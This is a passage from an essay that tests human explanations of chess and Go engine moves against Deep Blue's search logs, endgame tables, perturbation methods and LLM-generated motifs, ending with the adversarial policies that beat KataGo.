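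The lines Fritz printed support Nunn's explanation better than the log for the next move does. Fritz scored 36.Qb6 at 2.00 at depth 15 and 1.24 at depth 18, by which time its main line had White taking the pawn on a6 and Black replying ...e4. Two rounds later, Fritz had White retreat the queen and put the bishop on e4, and the score then stayed close to 1.04. For this one engine, then, the counterplay Nunn described was part of what lowered the queen move's score, though not by enough to change the choice.

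Hartston's phrase presents the pawn capture and the bishop move as one idea, but the log for move 37 is evidence against that. If Deep Blue had captured on b5 to prepare the bishop move, Be4 should have ranked first when the next search began. Deep Blue ranked Qb6 first through round ten and changed its choice in round eleven. When it captured the pawn, the next move in its calculated line was probably Qb6, and the moves that commentators admired as a single plan were separate decisions.

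Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich describe 36.axb5 as a breakthrough that opened the a-file, the column at the edge of the board, as a route into Black's position. This explanation is more likely to be literally true of Deep Blue than of most engines. Its chips scanned the board one file at a time and looked up a value for each side's rooks. The value depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file and whether minor pieces blocked the way or guarded its far end. The claim that Deep Blue played the move to open the file could therefore refer to a specific table entry, but showing that this entry decided the move would have required a breakdown of the scores.

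### Nunn's notes on the later games

Albert Silver also compared Nunn's notes with the logs for several moves in games 3 to 5. In some cases, the printed line contains almost exactly what Nunn described.

In game 4, Deep Blue moved a knight to c3 on move 23 and pushed a pawn to b4 on move 24. Nunn disliked both moves. He wrote that the first was clearly meant to prepare the second, which would drive a black knight away from c5 without letting it settle on e4. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, prints the log for move 23. In round nine, the line is knight to c3, Black's knight to c5, pawn to b4, Black's knight back to d7 and pawn to b5. Deep Blue had calculated this sequence before it played the first move. Nunn was right about the purpose, but he may have been too hard on the moves, since Komodo chose both seventeen years later.

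However, the machine was not carrying out a fixed plan. It started again at move 24, and in round nine it briefly rated a king move above the pawn push, by 62 to 60. The pawn push went clearly ahead only in round ten.

Kasparov was also suspicious of a pawn move, 11...h5, in game 5. Nunn found it surprising from a computer and described a sophisticated idea behind it. Black would push the pawn to h4, and White would have to defend the pawn on g3 or advance it. Advancing it would make f4 available to Black's pieces, especially a knight on g6. The log in a later part of *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015) has a line in which Black's knight goes to g6, the pawn goes to h4 and White's g-pawn advances.

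Even so, the log gives only part of the reason for the move. Castling was the main alternative, and the two moves had alternated as the top choice since round seven. In round ten, castling's score fell to −15 and 11...h5 replaced it with −5. The line that matches Nunn's note shows the continuation the machine predicted after the pawn move. It does not show why castling's score fell, and without that drop the machine might not have played 11...h5.

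Nunn's explanation of 29...Qg6, a queen move in the same game that led to a losing position, fits the log less well. He thought the machine had probably been attracted by the temporary gain of a pawn, which White soon won back. In the log's line, Black captures two pawns after the queens are exchanged and White captures two in return, so the search had already included White's recaptures. It scored the position at only 0.16 in Black's favour. The machine misjudged the resulting ending, but the printed line doesn't show that a temporary extra pawn caused the error.

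Nunn explained 16...Kh8 in game 3 by saying that "the computer cannot find a constructive plan." The leading move was a rook move in round six (with a score of 11), a pawn move in round seven (12) and the king move in round eight (9). The king move's score had fallen to −1 when time ran out in round nine. An alpha-beta search does not look for a plan even when it plays well, so Nunn's remark is not quite accurate as a description of the process, but he correctly sensed that the options were close in value.

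### The rook move in game 1

By move 44 of the first game, Kasparov was winning. Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, and the game ended, according to the score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The rook move had no visible purpose, and two of the machine's designers have since attributed it to a bug.

Their accounts agree on the bug but differ on what it did. A poster in Hyatt's thread quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, which says the bug made the machine play 44...Rd1, which lost at once, instead of 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Hsu described that move as random and traced the bug to how the program handled its time. His colleague Joe Hoane fixed it the night after game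 1.

Murray Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver about the bug for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), and a commenter on the Chessgames page *Deep Blue (Computer)* copied out the passage. In Silver's version, the program was unable to select a move and fell back on a fail-safe that picked one completely at random. In a radio interview with UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell said that the machine had been calculating a move to prolong the game and switched to a different one at the last second. This is closer to Hsu's account and describes a different fault, since the program had settled on a good move before losing it. In all these versions, the program did not put the rook on d1 for a strategic reason, even if a commentator could have found one.

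Nate Silver writes that Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence and never considered that it might be a bug. In Silver's account, anxiety about the move led Kasparov to resign the second game in a position that he could probably have drawn, and the bug likely allowed Deep Blue to win the match. Campbell said only that it "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

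Hyatt called this idle speculation. He had never seen Kasparov say such a thing, and he thought the collapse in game 6 looked like an ordinary mix-up in move order. Schaeffer and Plaat's observations at the match support him. They write that Kasparov was exuberant after game 1 and that the machine had played exactly as he expected. In comments after the match, Kasparov named game 2 as the one that had left a scar. Another poster in Hyatt's thread replied that the bug certainly happened and that a false impression of the machine's strength could have been one factor among several. Boyd (2015), in a radio essay for the University of Houston, concluded that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play.

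Hyatt, who had written a strong chess program, at first dismissed the idea that Deep Blue had played a random move. According to the poster who argued with him, he also offered an analysis in which 44...Rd1 might have been the best move the machine found, which would have meant that it had searched incredibly deep. He accepted that a bug had caused the move after someone quoted Hsu's book. His case is a small piece of evidence that even someone who knows how chess machines work can give a plausible chess reason for a move that was made without one.

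Later retellings have confused the two episodes. Finley, in an article about Nate Silver's book, notes that people disagree on whether the puzzling move came late in game 1 or early in game 2. Finley then quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" and reports that the move resulted from a bug. Albert Silver connects Seirawan's remark with game 2. Readers of Finley's version would conclude that the celebrated defensive move was an accident, but the log for 37.Be4 shows an ordinary search with a routine switch from one preferred move to another.

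The bug also limits the logs' value as evidence. In the comments under Albert Silver's article on the cheating accusation, a reader quotes Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked for IBM, as saying that the logs show every move as Deep Blue's preferred line just before it was played. If Hsu is right, this cannot be true of 44...Rd1. The reader objects that IBM could have altered the logs before releasing them, and nobody can rule this out by repeating the searches because the machine is gone. Still, Crafty's very similar switch from Qb6 to Be4 makes the log for that move easy to believe.

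### How far these cases generalise

Deep Blue made 260 moves in the match, some from its library of openings. The moves discussed here are a tiny share of that total, and people picked most of them because they were hard to understand. The moves 37.Be4 and 11...h5 became famous because Kasparov thought a computer could not have played them, and 44...Rd1 became famous because it made no sense. Albert Silver chose his positions partly to show where Komodo and Deep Blue agreed or differed.

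This selection probably makes commentators look less accurate than they are, because nobody writes articles about moves like recapturing a queen, where the obvious explanation is nearly always right. To estimate how often commentary misstates the reason for a move, someone would have to draw moves at random from the match, collect the annotators' notes on each, and compare them with the log. Many of these comparisons would still be inconclusive, because the log would record a falling score but not the reason for it.

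## Human explanations checked against later computer analysis

Some endings have so few pieces that a program can list every possible position with its exact result, so nobody needs a log. This list is called an endgame table. To build one, a program works backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates. It marks each position from which White can move into a finished win, then each position in which every Black move leads to a marked one. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked.

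A program that plays from the table looks up the position after each legal move and chooses the quickest win. It does not search during the game and has no evaluation function. The full reason for a move might be that it leaves 37 moves to the win and no other move leaves fewer. A comment such as "White restricts the knight" can still be true of the position, and may describe a pattern across many of the moves, but the program did not choose its moves on that basis.

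### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the analysts Kling and Horwitz published a defence for a lone knight against two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, and its king stays close by. They judged the ending a draw in all but trivial cases, and their verdict stood for more than a century. However, the quarterly EG notes that their book gave no analysis of the position.

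John Roycroft, an endgame scholar and the editor of *EG*, suggested the ending to Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who computed a complete table. *EG* announced in 1983 that White wins from almost every position, though the longest wins take 66 moves. In the example *EG* printed, White captures the knight on move 66 and gives checkmate three moves later. The merit claim "Black draws because the king and knight form a fortress" had therefore been false for 132 years.

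Roycroft then tried to learn the ending. In an earlier test on rook against knight, his play had matched the table move for move. From October 1984 he studied the two bishops with very little access to Thompson's table and played against it. He later studied and played against it again after unlimited access. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he achieved only partial mastery of the ending.

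His written account of the longest win has five phases. White first spends up to a dozen moves freeing a trapped king or bishop. Over about 14 more moves, White drives Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz formation. White then needs about eight moves to reach one of only four known positions that break the formation permanently. The fourth phase lasts more than 20 moves, and in the fifth White wins the knight in about a dozen.

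The phase lasts more than 20 moves, nearly a third of the win, and Roycroft could say little about how it works. He wrote that no textbook contained it and that it was at times marked by "excruciating slowness and mystery". Black repeatedly tries and fails to rebuild the old formation. So Kling and Horwitz had found a real obstacle, even though they were wrong about the result.

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, wanted rules that both computers and people could use. He doubted that experts could supply them by introspection, and thought experts were nearly always wrong to be confident that they could state their own rules. His colleague Muggleton therefore had a program learn rules from sequences of moves, in a pilot study that Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint.

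The study covered only the opening stage of the 66-move win, in which White has at most 12 moves to release a bishop from the corner. Muggleton took four yes-or-no questions about the position from Roycroft's commentary, such as whether White could capture the knight, and four possible actions, such as moving the king towards a certain square. Six sequences of moves were enough for the program to produce rules that handled good defence, and seven more covered bad defence. Roycroft found the results intuitively correct. But Muggleton had not shown that the method would work elsewhere in the ending or that it could produce optimal play, and he had no satisfactory way to explain a whole sequence of moves.

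Correct rules can also be useless to a reader. Muggleton describes earlier work by Quinlan, whose program learned rules for classifying endgame positions as won, drawn or lost. Exhaustive checks proved the rules correct, and the rules ran up to a hundred times faster than the usual methods, but chess experts could not understand them at all.

### Three accounts of one win

The Glasgow group next studied the ending of queen against two bishops, where a table had again contradicted the textbooks. Roycroft sent 13 masters and analysts a 71-move win and asked them to describe the main features of the play. The 13 included John Nunn, who later annotated Deep Blue's games. Only three replied, all anonymously.

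| Reply | How it divides the 71 moves | What it says about White's king |
|---|---|---|
| A | No special phases | Not very active |
| B | Breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60 | Must advance, with the queen's help |
| C | Breaks after moves 10 and 43 | Keeps watch while the queen works like a sheepdog |

All three accounts describe White squeezing Black's pieces until Black has to give ground, and mention a defensive formation that White has to prevent. They differ on whether the play divides into phases and, if so, where each one begins and ends. Roycroft had enclosed his own five phases for the bishops as an optional guide, so the two people who found phases may have been following his example.

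The master who wrote reply B had doubts about the exercise. People invent phases when they translate the computer's play, the master wrote, "but are they really there?" The master recognised every manoeuvre in the win but could see no rule for ordering them correctly, and suspected none existed. Even so, the master thought teachers should keep devising patterns, "real or imaginary", because a player needs some organised procedure and does not have to win in the fewest moves.

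Someone could test these accounts by teaching each to a different group of players and having them play the ending against the table. If the players who learned reply C's stages won more often, the stages would be useful and would probably correspond to something in the play, even though the program had not followed them.

### Annotation by result

In an ordinary game the annotator has no tablebase but usually knows who won. Chess players call it "annotation by result" when a commentator reads a winning plan back into the winner's moves. Suppose White moves a rook to e1 on move 15 and wins with an attack down the e-file on move 30. The annotator writes that the rook move prepared the attack. But White may have moved the rook to guard a pawn, and the attack may have become possible only when Black blundered on move 28. If White had lost, the annotator might have called the rook move slow.

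An engine's evaluation can have the same effect as the result of the game. In *The Axiom System*, a series of articles on Lichess, a chess coach recommends that White push a pawn to b4 because the move stops Black's own pawn from reaching b4, shuts in a rook and leaves Black with a weak pawn to defend. The coach then admits that b4 is not among the engine's top four moves and that the engine ranks a4 higher. The coach has equally fluent reasons for a4, which attacks the last defender of Black's light squares on that side. The coach also has an argument against a4, in case the engine had rated it poorly, which is that White is behind in development and should keep the position closed.

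This is a single position chosen by the coach, so it doesn't show how often annotators do the same, but it does show that a persuasive explanation may be very weak evidence that the move is good. An experimenter could measure how weak by telling half of a group of annotators that the engine chose b4 and the other half that it chose a4. If readers found both sets of notes equally convincing, the notes wouldn't help them tell which move was better.

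The coach draws the much stronger conclusion that principles cannot help anyone past the beginner stage choose between moves, because several principles apply in every position, they favor different moves, and no higher rule ranks them. But older engines, including Deep Blue, did rank conflicting features, using the weights in their handwritten evaluation functions. A strong player may weigh principles similarly without being able to state the weights.

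### Hendriks and his critics

Willy Hendriks, a Dutch trainer, made the best-known case against strategic explanation in his book *Move First, Think Later* (2012), which *John Watson Book Review #103* quotes at length. Many chess books tell the reader to study the features of a position, form a plan and only then look for a move. Hendriks thinks nobody plays this way, including the people who write the books. In his view, an author who picks a position to illustrate a principle already knows the strongest move, and then describes the position so that the move seems to follow from the description.

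One of Hendriks's examples comes from a book by Jeremy Silman, an American teacher who tells players to look for "imbalances", or differences between the two sides. White has a bishop against a black knight on b6, which Silman treats as the main feature of the position. Hendriks replies that the knight is bad only because White can advance a pawn from a2 to a4 and then a5, where it attacks the knight, and another pawn on b3 can keep the knight out of c4. A player who doesn't think of these moves cannot see that the knight is bad. Hendriks concludes that a feature means nothing until the player connects it with an effective move, and that players see the two at about the same time.

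On Hendriks's view, "the knight was bad" can be a good claim about the merit of the pawn moves, because it sums up what they achieve. It is less reliable as an account of how even a human player found them. Annotators who explain engine moves by analogy with human thinking may therefore be wrong about the humans as well. Hendriks supports this with examples and general ideas from cognitive science, but Watson found the links to psychology rather tenuous. Settling the order in which players notice features and moves would require recording them thinking aloud.

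Watson agrees with most of Hendriks's argument and had been making a similar one for years, but he thinks one of Hendriks's examples counts against it. A pupil playing White had a bishop on c3 aimed at the black king on h8, with the diagonal blocked by White's pawn on d4. The pupil could have sacrificed the other bishop on e4 to lure away the black pawn on d5, then pushed the d4 pawn to open the diagonal, but took a pawn instead. Hendriks explains that seeing the indirect attack on the king was essential for starting to look for the right move, which to Watson looks suspiciously like thinking first and moving later.

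Watson also defends a few simple verbal rules. In another of Hendriks's positions, the winning move is a queen retreat to h1, and Hendriks says the only useful remark about the position is the move itself. Watson suggests looking at every capture, check and threat of mate, which leaves only three non-trivial moves, including the retreat. He adds that "pretty lies" about general principles often help developing players find their bearings, and that a book can be extremely useful even if it is wrong about how people think.

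Silman gives a similar defence in his review of *Move First Think Later*. He says that strong players rely on tens of thousands of patterns absorbed from master games, but that most of his students won't study that many. Talking about imbalances, he argues, gives them some of the patterns in a form they will accept. He also points out that Hendriks uses the same vocabulary to explain his own moves. This is a fair complaint about the book's tone, but it doesn't answer the main argument, since Hendriks accepts that words can describe a move after someone has found it.

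The grandmaster Jacob Aagaard objected to a different chapter, about "critical moments". In one of his games, he saw that his intended pawn push would allow a strong bishop move. He thought for almost 50 minutes, found an excellent reply and won. Hendriks suggested that Aagaard could call the moment critical only with hindsight, because the excellent reply might not have existed. Aagaard answered on the Quality Chess blog that Hendriks had confused critical moments with turning points, which are moves where the evaluation changes and which people identify afterwards. He defined a critical moment as a complex problem in which failing to find a good move will have serious consequences, and said he had recognised this one at the board, before he had a solution.

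Hendriks, in *Under the sign of uncertainty*, replied that difficulty is a matter of degree. By Aagaard's definition, he wrote, his own games might contain fifteen critical moments each. He also imagined a weaker player who spends 50 minutes choosing between three equal moves and later loses in time trouble, and argued that nobody would use that game to illustrate a critical moment.

Aagaard is right that a player can sense trouble before finding the way out. But his account also fits Hendriks's main thesis quite well, because a particular move by his opponent alerted him. Players could test the concept of critical moments by marking them on their score sheets during the game. An engine could then show whether the choice of move mattered more at those points than elsewhere.

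### How to measure a rate of false annotations

Hendriks, Watson, Silman and Aagaard argue from chosen examples, and none of them counts how often annotators' claims turn out to be false. Hendriks and Watson did count a related thing, how well two bishops score against two knights. The side with the bishops scored 58% in more than 61,000 games. Hendriks noted that these players were rated 36 points higher on average, which by itself predicts about 55%. Adjusting for the rating gap leaves the bishops with only 53%. Watson replied that strong players tend to allow the exchange when they get something in return, such as more space, so the games understate what the bishops are worth. Both corrections are reasonable, but they move the estimate in opposite directions.

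Counting false annotations would be harder. Anyone can compare an annotator's exclamation marks and question marks with an engine's scores in seconds, but this doesn't test whether the written explanations are true. The coach's push to b4 does stop Black's pawn from reaching that square, even though the engine prefers at least four other moves. An annotator can also praise the best move for a benefit it doesn't have.

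A researcher could start by sampling annotated games at random, then sampling claims from their notes at random. Coders would classify each claim as a process claim or a merit claim. Many comments could be either, so the coding rules would need to cover ambiguous phrases such as "in order to".

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a failure before looking at any engine output. For example, as a merit claim, "White's pawn move to h3 keeps the black knight out of g4" implies that the knight would have been well placed there. The researcher could have White play the best other move that leaves g4 open and let an engine score Black's replies. The claim might count as a failure if the knight move scores more than 0.2 pawns worse than Black's best reply. The researcher would need to fix the engine version and search length too, since an engine's assessment can change, as Rybka's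 did over thirteen hours on the ending from Deep Blue's second game. A pilot study could avoid this problem by using only endings with seven pieces or fewer, for which complete tables exist.

Most published games come without a search log or notes the player made at the time, so many process claims would be impossible to check. The researcher should report how many claims remained undecided, because excluding them could change the rate a great deal.

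Two people should judge every claim without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each judge fails 30 claims out of 100 and they agree on 84. Two judges who each failed 30 claims at random would agree on about 58. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is (84 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is decent agreement, but the judges would still have 16 claims to discuss.

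Suppose that after the discussion the final count is still 30 failures in 100. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.30, n is 100 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 22% to 40%. To get within five percentage points either way, the researcher would need about 320 claims.

This assumes that the claims are independent, but an annotator who misreads a game will probably make several related mistakes. If the 100 claims came from ten games and the results within each game were moderately correlated (0.2, say), they would be only as informative as about 36 independent claims, and the interval would widen to roughly 18% to 46%. Taking one or two claims from each of many games is therefore better than taking ten from each of a few.

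A single failure rate could also hide a large difference between the two kinds of claim. If 70 of the invented claims were about merit and 10 of those failed, the rate for merit claims would be 14%. The other 20 failures would be among the 30 process claims, a rate of 67%.

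## Testing an explanation on altered and unseen positions

Suppose an annotator writes that an engine moved a rook to the e-file because the file was open. If that was the reason, the move should no longer score higher than the alternatives when a pawn blocks the rook's path. Whether the file is open should also help distinguish good positions from bad ones in lines the annotator has never looked at. Anyone with an engine can check both predictions without a log of the original search.

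Scoring an altered position is an experiment on the engine, so it can support or weaken a process claim. Sorting unseen positions mainly tests the merit claim that an open file is good for the side with the rook.

### Removing a piece

The simplest alteration is to remove a piece and score the position again. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) describes a position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but removing the queen changes the score a lot because White is then a queen down, so older methods marked the queen as important.

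Their own method, SARFA, compares the moves with one another. It turns each move's score Q into a share, e^Q divided by the sum of e^Q over all the moves, and measures how far the chosen move's share drops when a piece disappears. Call this drop Δp. The importance of the piece is then

2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here K is 1 if the other moves keep their standing relative to one another, and it falls towards 0 as that standing changes.

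Suppose the move to b6 scores 2.0 and the only two alternatives score 0.5 each, which gives b6 a share of 69%. Without White's queen, all three scores fall by about the same amount, so the share stays at 69% and the queen's importance is 0. Without the knight, the score for b6 might fall to −1.0 and its share to 10%, which would make the knight's importance 0.74.

Black also has a pawn on c6, and removing it makes a different bishop move, to b4, much better. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant to the move the engine played. SARFA's factor K discounts such pieces because a player wouldn't count them as part of the tactic. If b4 rose to 2.0 in the invented example, the pawn's importance would be 0.37, half the knight's. But the pawn would be a large part of why the engine preferred b6 to b4, since the two moves would score the same without it.

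Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without help and 72% with a SARFA map of the important pieces. With maps from two older methods, they solved 41% and 25%, fewer than without a map. In a separate set of 100 puzzles, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. SARFA ranked a randomly chosen marked piece above a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time.

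These results are good for a teaching tool but are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because they measure whether the maps help people or match what experts would say. Each puzzle also had a single correct move, usually for a tactical reason, and such reasons are often short enough to state in full.

SARFA removes one piece at a time, which can mislead when two pieces do the same job. If either of two rooks could guard a square alone, removing one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) avoids this by averaging a piece's effect over every combination of the other pieces. The method first converts the engine's score for a position into White's chance of winning, then explains that value.

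In Spinnato's smallest example, White has two rooks against a queen and the chances are even. The engine scored the position with and without the queen.

| Other pieces on the board, besides the kings | White's chance without the queen | White's chance with the queen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7% | 1/3 |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% | 27.7% | 1/6 |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% | 28.3% | 1/6 |
| Both rooks | 99.7% | 50% | 1/3 |

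The weights come from imagining that someone adds the three pieces in a random order, so the queen comes first a third of the time. The weighted average of the changes is −56 percentage points for the queen. The same calculation gives each rook +28, so the three values add up to zero. Taking the queen off the real position would change White's chance by 50 points, so 56 is not the effect of removing it, and Spinnato warns readers against this misreading.

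The number of boards doubles with each additional piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings. The kings have to stay because engines can't score a board without them. In a 2015 game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move to g1, and the method couldn't give the king any credit for it.

The method detects differences between engines. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a white rook was worth 41 points to White and the black queen 30 to Black under Stockfish's scores, while each was worth 35 under Leela's. An annotator describing the position in words would probably have given the same account for both engines.

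Removing a piece also changes the tactics, which is a bigger problem for any deletion test. In one of Spinnato's examples, White is losing, and the method finds that White's pawn on f4 helps Black. The pawn stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7. Without it, the rook gives check, and on several of the altered boards White can force mate. If it was White's turn, the new position is illegal because Black's king is already in check. Spinnato then gives the move to Black, which is another change unrelated to the pawn's value.

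Nunn's explanation of 37.Be4 in Deep Blue's second game, that it stopped Black's e-pawn from advancing, would be awkward to test by removing the pawn and checking whether an engine still chooses Be4. The pawn also kept Black's bishop passive, so removing it would activate the bishop, which is what the pawn's advance was supposed to do. If the engine then chose a different move, nobody could tell whether this was because the threat had gone or because the bishop had become active.

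Smaller alterations help, such as moving a piece one square or swapping it for a weaker one, as does trying several that remove the feature in different ways. If the engine's choice changes every time, the cause is less likely to be a side effect of one particular alteration. Testing a feature that consists of an absence, such as an open file, requires adding pieces instead. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA cannot mark an empty square as important and suggest adding pieces as a remedy.

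### Changing the engine

An experimenter can also alter the program instead of the position. To test Nunn's explanation, they could make the program skip Black's move ...e4 throughout the search. Crafty would be suitable because it switched from Qb6 to Be4 much as Deep Blue did. If it still switched with ...e4 forbidden, the pawn push would not have been necessary for its choice. That result would be strong evidence about Crafty and moderate evidence about Deep Blue.

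Switching off one term of a handwritten evaluation, such as king safety, means little unless the result is compared with switching off other terms. When two moves score as closely as Be4 and Qb6 did, almost any change to the weights might reverse their order. If switching off any one of 20 terms out of 30 changes the move, the result doesn't single out king safety. The test can also miss a feature that decided the choice. Two terms, such as a bonus for blocking a pawn and a penalty for the blocked side's lack of mobility, may reward the same feature, so switching off only one of them might leave the move unchanged.

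Current versions of Stockfish have no handwritten evaluation terms to switch off. Spinnato describes a partial substitute from Pálsson and Björnsson, who divided Stockfish's evaluation among human-defined concepts, including material, passed pawns and king safety, and compared the handwritten evaluation with the neural one. Their figures cover only the evaluation, and a long search can lead Stockfish to a different move from the one the evaluation favors.

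Limiting the search can test an explanation with any engine. A tactic 15 ply away cannot explain why a move already leads at a depth of one ply. If a move takes the lead only after a long search, its initial appeal cannot be the whole reason.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each taken from the last point at which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had played a losing move in all ten after 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. For those eight positions, an explanation of the winning move has to include something that the longer search found.

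The point at which a move takes the lead is not always clear. In one of the ten games, a winning move ranked first at 50,000 visits, lost its place at 100,000 and regained it at 250,000. An experimenter should therefore repeat any test at several search lengths. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how tense a Go position is by making small changes to the board, and the overall pattern stayed stable when KataGo's search ranged from 20 to 200 visits per position.

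### Motifs on unseen positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested explanations on positions the explainer had not seen. They asked language models why Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each answer had to name a motif, a feature that a position either has or lacks. The model wrote the motif as a short program that returns True or False for any board, so nobody had to judge whether a phrase like "active pieces" applied.

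Press and Golubev drew 100 starting positions at random from master games. In each, the best move gave an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, and no other move gave more than half a pawn. They left out forced mates and overwhelming advantages, where the explanation is often trivial. Stockfish then played on from the best move and from a weaker one, branching into several lines. They kept only quiet positions from these lines, with no check and no obvious capture.

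Each starting position came with 12 positives, 12 negatives and eight nearby negatives. The positives are boards where the best move's advantage has survived, and the negatives are boards that follow the weaker move. The nearby negatives begin with the best move, but the same side later plays an inferior move and loses the advantage. They often look very similar to the positives, because the two kinds of line can differ in only their last two ply.

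Press and Golubev showed the model four positives and four negatives. They then ran its motif on the remaining eight positives, the remaining eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives. The motif's score was the lowest share of correct answers among the three groups.

In one position the best move was a pawn capture on d4, and the alternative was a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" held on the positives and failed on the negatives, but it also held on a nearby negative, where it should have failed because the advantage had gone. If it held on all eight nearby negatives, its accuracies on the positives, negatives and nearby negatives would be 100%, 100% and 0%. The average would be 67%, but the motif's score would be 0.

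Most of the motifs that models wrote when asked directly were of this kind. One from GPT-5.5 checked only whether White had bishops on c1 and g2. The average score with direct prompting ranged from 3.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 17.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some answers were good. Another motif from GPT-5.5, that an advanced White bishop attacked a square next to Black's king, scored 87.5%.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a model build a stock of motifs beforehand. The model proposes 100 motifs one at a time and gets feedback on each from 200,000 positions, half of them winning and half losing. BinProp keeps a motif if it is more common in the winning half by over one percentage point and doesn't overlap too much with a better one. For example, "Ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp selects up to three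 motifs that are common in winning positions and fit the eight boards the model was shown.

With BinProp, average scores ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3.5 to 29.6% for Fable 5. All eight models improved, though DeepSeek's small gain may be due to chance. Fitting the motifs to the boards seems to matter most. When Press and Golubev skipped this step and chose motifs only by how common they were in winning positions, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the study, so the figures for direct prompting may be out of date.

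These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A program that tossed a coin for every board would get about four out of eight right in each group, and the lowest of its three results would average about 2.8, a score of 35%. That is higher than BinProp's best. Motifs can do worse than a coin because the boards within a group are so similar that a motif tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. BinProp is clearly better than direct prompting, but a score of 29.6% doesn't mean that 30% of its explanations are correct.

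Because of the nearby negatives, the test also requires more of an explanation than most annotators claim. Suppose White's best move wins control of an open file, and White later loses its advantage by weakening its king while its rook stays on the file. "White controls the file" is still true, so it counts as an error, even if the file was an excellent reason for the original move. To score well, a motif has to track who is better after many kinds of mistake, which favours broad measures of advantage over specific reasons. This may be why 19 of Fable 5's 20 BinProp motifs combine several ideas, so that the same motif can hold because of a weak pawn in one position and an attack on the king in another.

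Press and Golubev checked the score against two other standards. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and used each to pick the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who did not know the scores or which method had produced each explanation. In 232 choices, the players preferred the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, so the survey alone barely rules out chance, if at all. But two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so no score could match their choices much better than that. On questions where the players were unanimous, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time.

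None of this measures fidelity to the engine. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well ideas separate good positions from bad, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A motif could score 100% merely because it correlates with whatever Stockfish's network responds to. The score therefore tests merit claims, and does so much better than asking whether an explanation sounds right. To support a process claim, someone would have to alter positions so that only a high-scoring motif changed, and see whether Stockfish changed its move.

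### The attacks on KataGo

The tests so far start from positions that came up in ordinary play. An explanation can pass them all and still fail on unusual positions, so a critic may do better to search for positions where the explanation predicts the wrong move.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Players learn to count a surrounded group's liberties and to look for separate empty spaces inside it, called eyes. A group with two eyes is safe. If KataGo leaves a surrounded group alone and plays elsewhere, a commentator will naturally explain that it judged the group to be safe, and most readers will assume it did so roughly as a human player would.

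Wang and colleagues trained another program only to beat KataGo. It offers a small cluster of stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's own stones join up in a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The attacking program plays Go poorly in general, and amateurs beat it.

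KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In a game that the team's expert analysed, a player with only a few months' experience might have found the move that would have saved the ring. So "KataGo left the group alone because it was safe" was false as a merit claim. KataGo's network may have rated the group as safe, but it evidently did not reach that rating by counting as a player would.

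Wang and colleagues also ran a clean version of the altered-position test. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke a complete ring. The change made no difference for a player, because no group's safety changed, the best moves stayed the same, and the score moved by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

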